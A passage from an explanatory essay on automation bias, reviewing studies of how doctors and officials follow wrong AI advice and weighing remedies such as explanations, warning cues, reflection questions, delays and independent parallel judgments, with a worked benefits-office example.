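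Spitzer and colleagues tested whether giving reviewers better explanations reduces blind trust. In their study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
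|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The reasoning group's larger gain probably came partly from GPT-4 being right slightly more often in that format. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

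Showing reviewers a list of alternatives may not keep them open-minded. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, but radiologists still mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

Explanations have had mixed results elsewhere too. According to Buijsman and colleagues, popular techniques for explaining AI systems haven't made people better at rejecting wrong outputs or accepting right ones. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people learned that an automated aid made twice as many errors as they did. They trusted it more when they were told why it might err.

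### Warnings about a particular output

Jovchevski and colleagues prefer to warn people when an output may be wrong, and they call such a warning a defeater. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the output's basis, such as a message that the absence records are out of date. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, such as a note that the claimant applied for 11 jobs last month.

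Buijsman and colleagues give a real case where a defeater would help. NarxCare, an American system that assesses whether patients might be addicted to opioids, can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet. A warning that a vet wrote the prescription would give the doctor a reason to discount the score. But, as with the absence codes, someone would have to anticipate the problem before building the warning.

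When Buijsman and colleagues proposed such warnings in 2025, they admitted that evidence for them was "still wanting". *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the team behind the Pakistani trial, tested something similar. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

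The result is encouraging, but the doctors saw all the cues together, so it's unclear which ones helped. They may also have shifted their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light, which works as long as the other models detect the error. Planted errors may be easier to detect than a strong model's own mistakes. Models with similar training could miss the same errors, and a green light on a wrong answer might then make doctors trust that answer more.

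### Questions, delays and deciding first

The other remedy that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss is reflection machines, which ask the reviewer questions instead of giving her another answer. Before an official suspends Clara's benefit, a reflection machine might ask the official what could explain Clara's absences other than a lack of interest in work. The question could prompt the official to phone Clara, and unlike a defeater, it does not require anyone to have foreseen her reason.

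Jovchevski and colleagues cite research suggesting that such questions can strengthen critical thinking, but give no figures on how many wrong decisions the questions prevent. They acknowledge that officials might learn to type an acceptable answer and move on, and hope that unpredictable follow-up questions will prevent this. Follow-ups would take more of officials' time, and an office that bought a language model to clear a backlog may soon want to switch the questions off.

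A forced delay is simpler, but there is less reason to expect it to help much on its own. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong AI advice more often, but it made their errors larger when they did. Extra time might therefore make these errors smaller without making them less frequent.

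In the same experiment, making their own estimates before seeing the AI's output did not always stop experts from following wrong advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to AI advice that contradicted their estimates, which improved 29 results and spoiled 38 that had been right. In another experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people first judged whether a partner in a game would cooperate, and some then received advice. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated if they got no advice, compared with 44 percent if they got advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect, whereas in the Dutch experiments people followed algorithms and experts about equally.

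Neither experiment rules out some benefit from deciding first, which did improve predictions about bail and loans. But deciding first takes extra work, and people who hold on to their own judgment ignore some good advice as well as some bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors much less once they had formed their own first ideas.

### Keeping the two judgments separate

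Buijsman and colleagues would rather give people and AI systems separate work than have people correct a machine's answers. They describe a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and an AI system examined X-rays independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the patient went for further tests. This saved a lot of work and improved cancer detection. They contrast this with a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23 percent worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports.

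The benefits office could do something similar by having its official decide each claim without seeing the program's result. She and the program would agree on 830 claims, 790 of them correctly, and a colleague would settle the other 170. If the colleague got 80 percent of those right, the office would get 926 claims right, compared with 900 for the program alone and 885 for the official when she sees the program's result first. To improve on the program alone, the colleague would have to get more than 110 of the 170 right, which a careless one might not do.

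The office would still have to pay officials to decide all 1,000 claims by hand. But the officials would keep their skill at deciding claims, and each disagreement would identify a claimant worth phoning.
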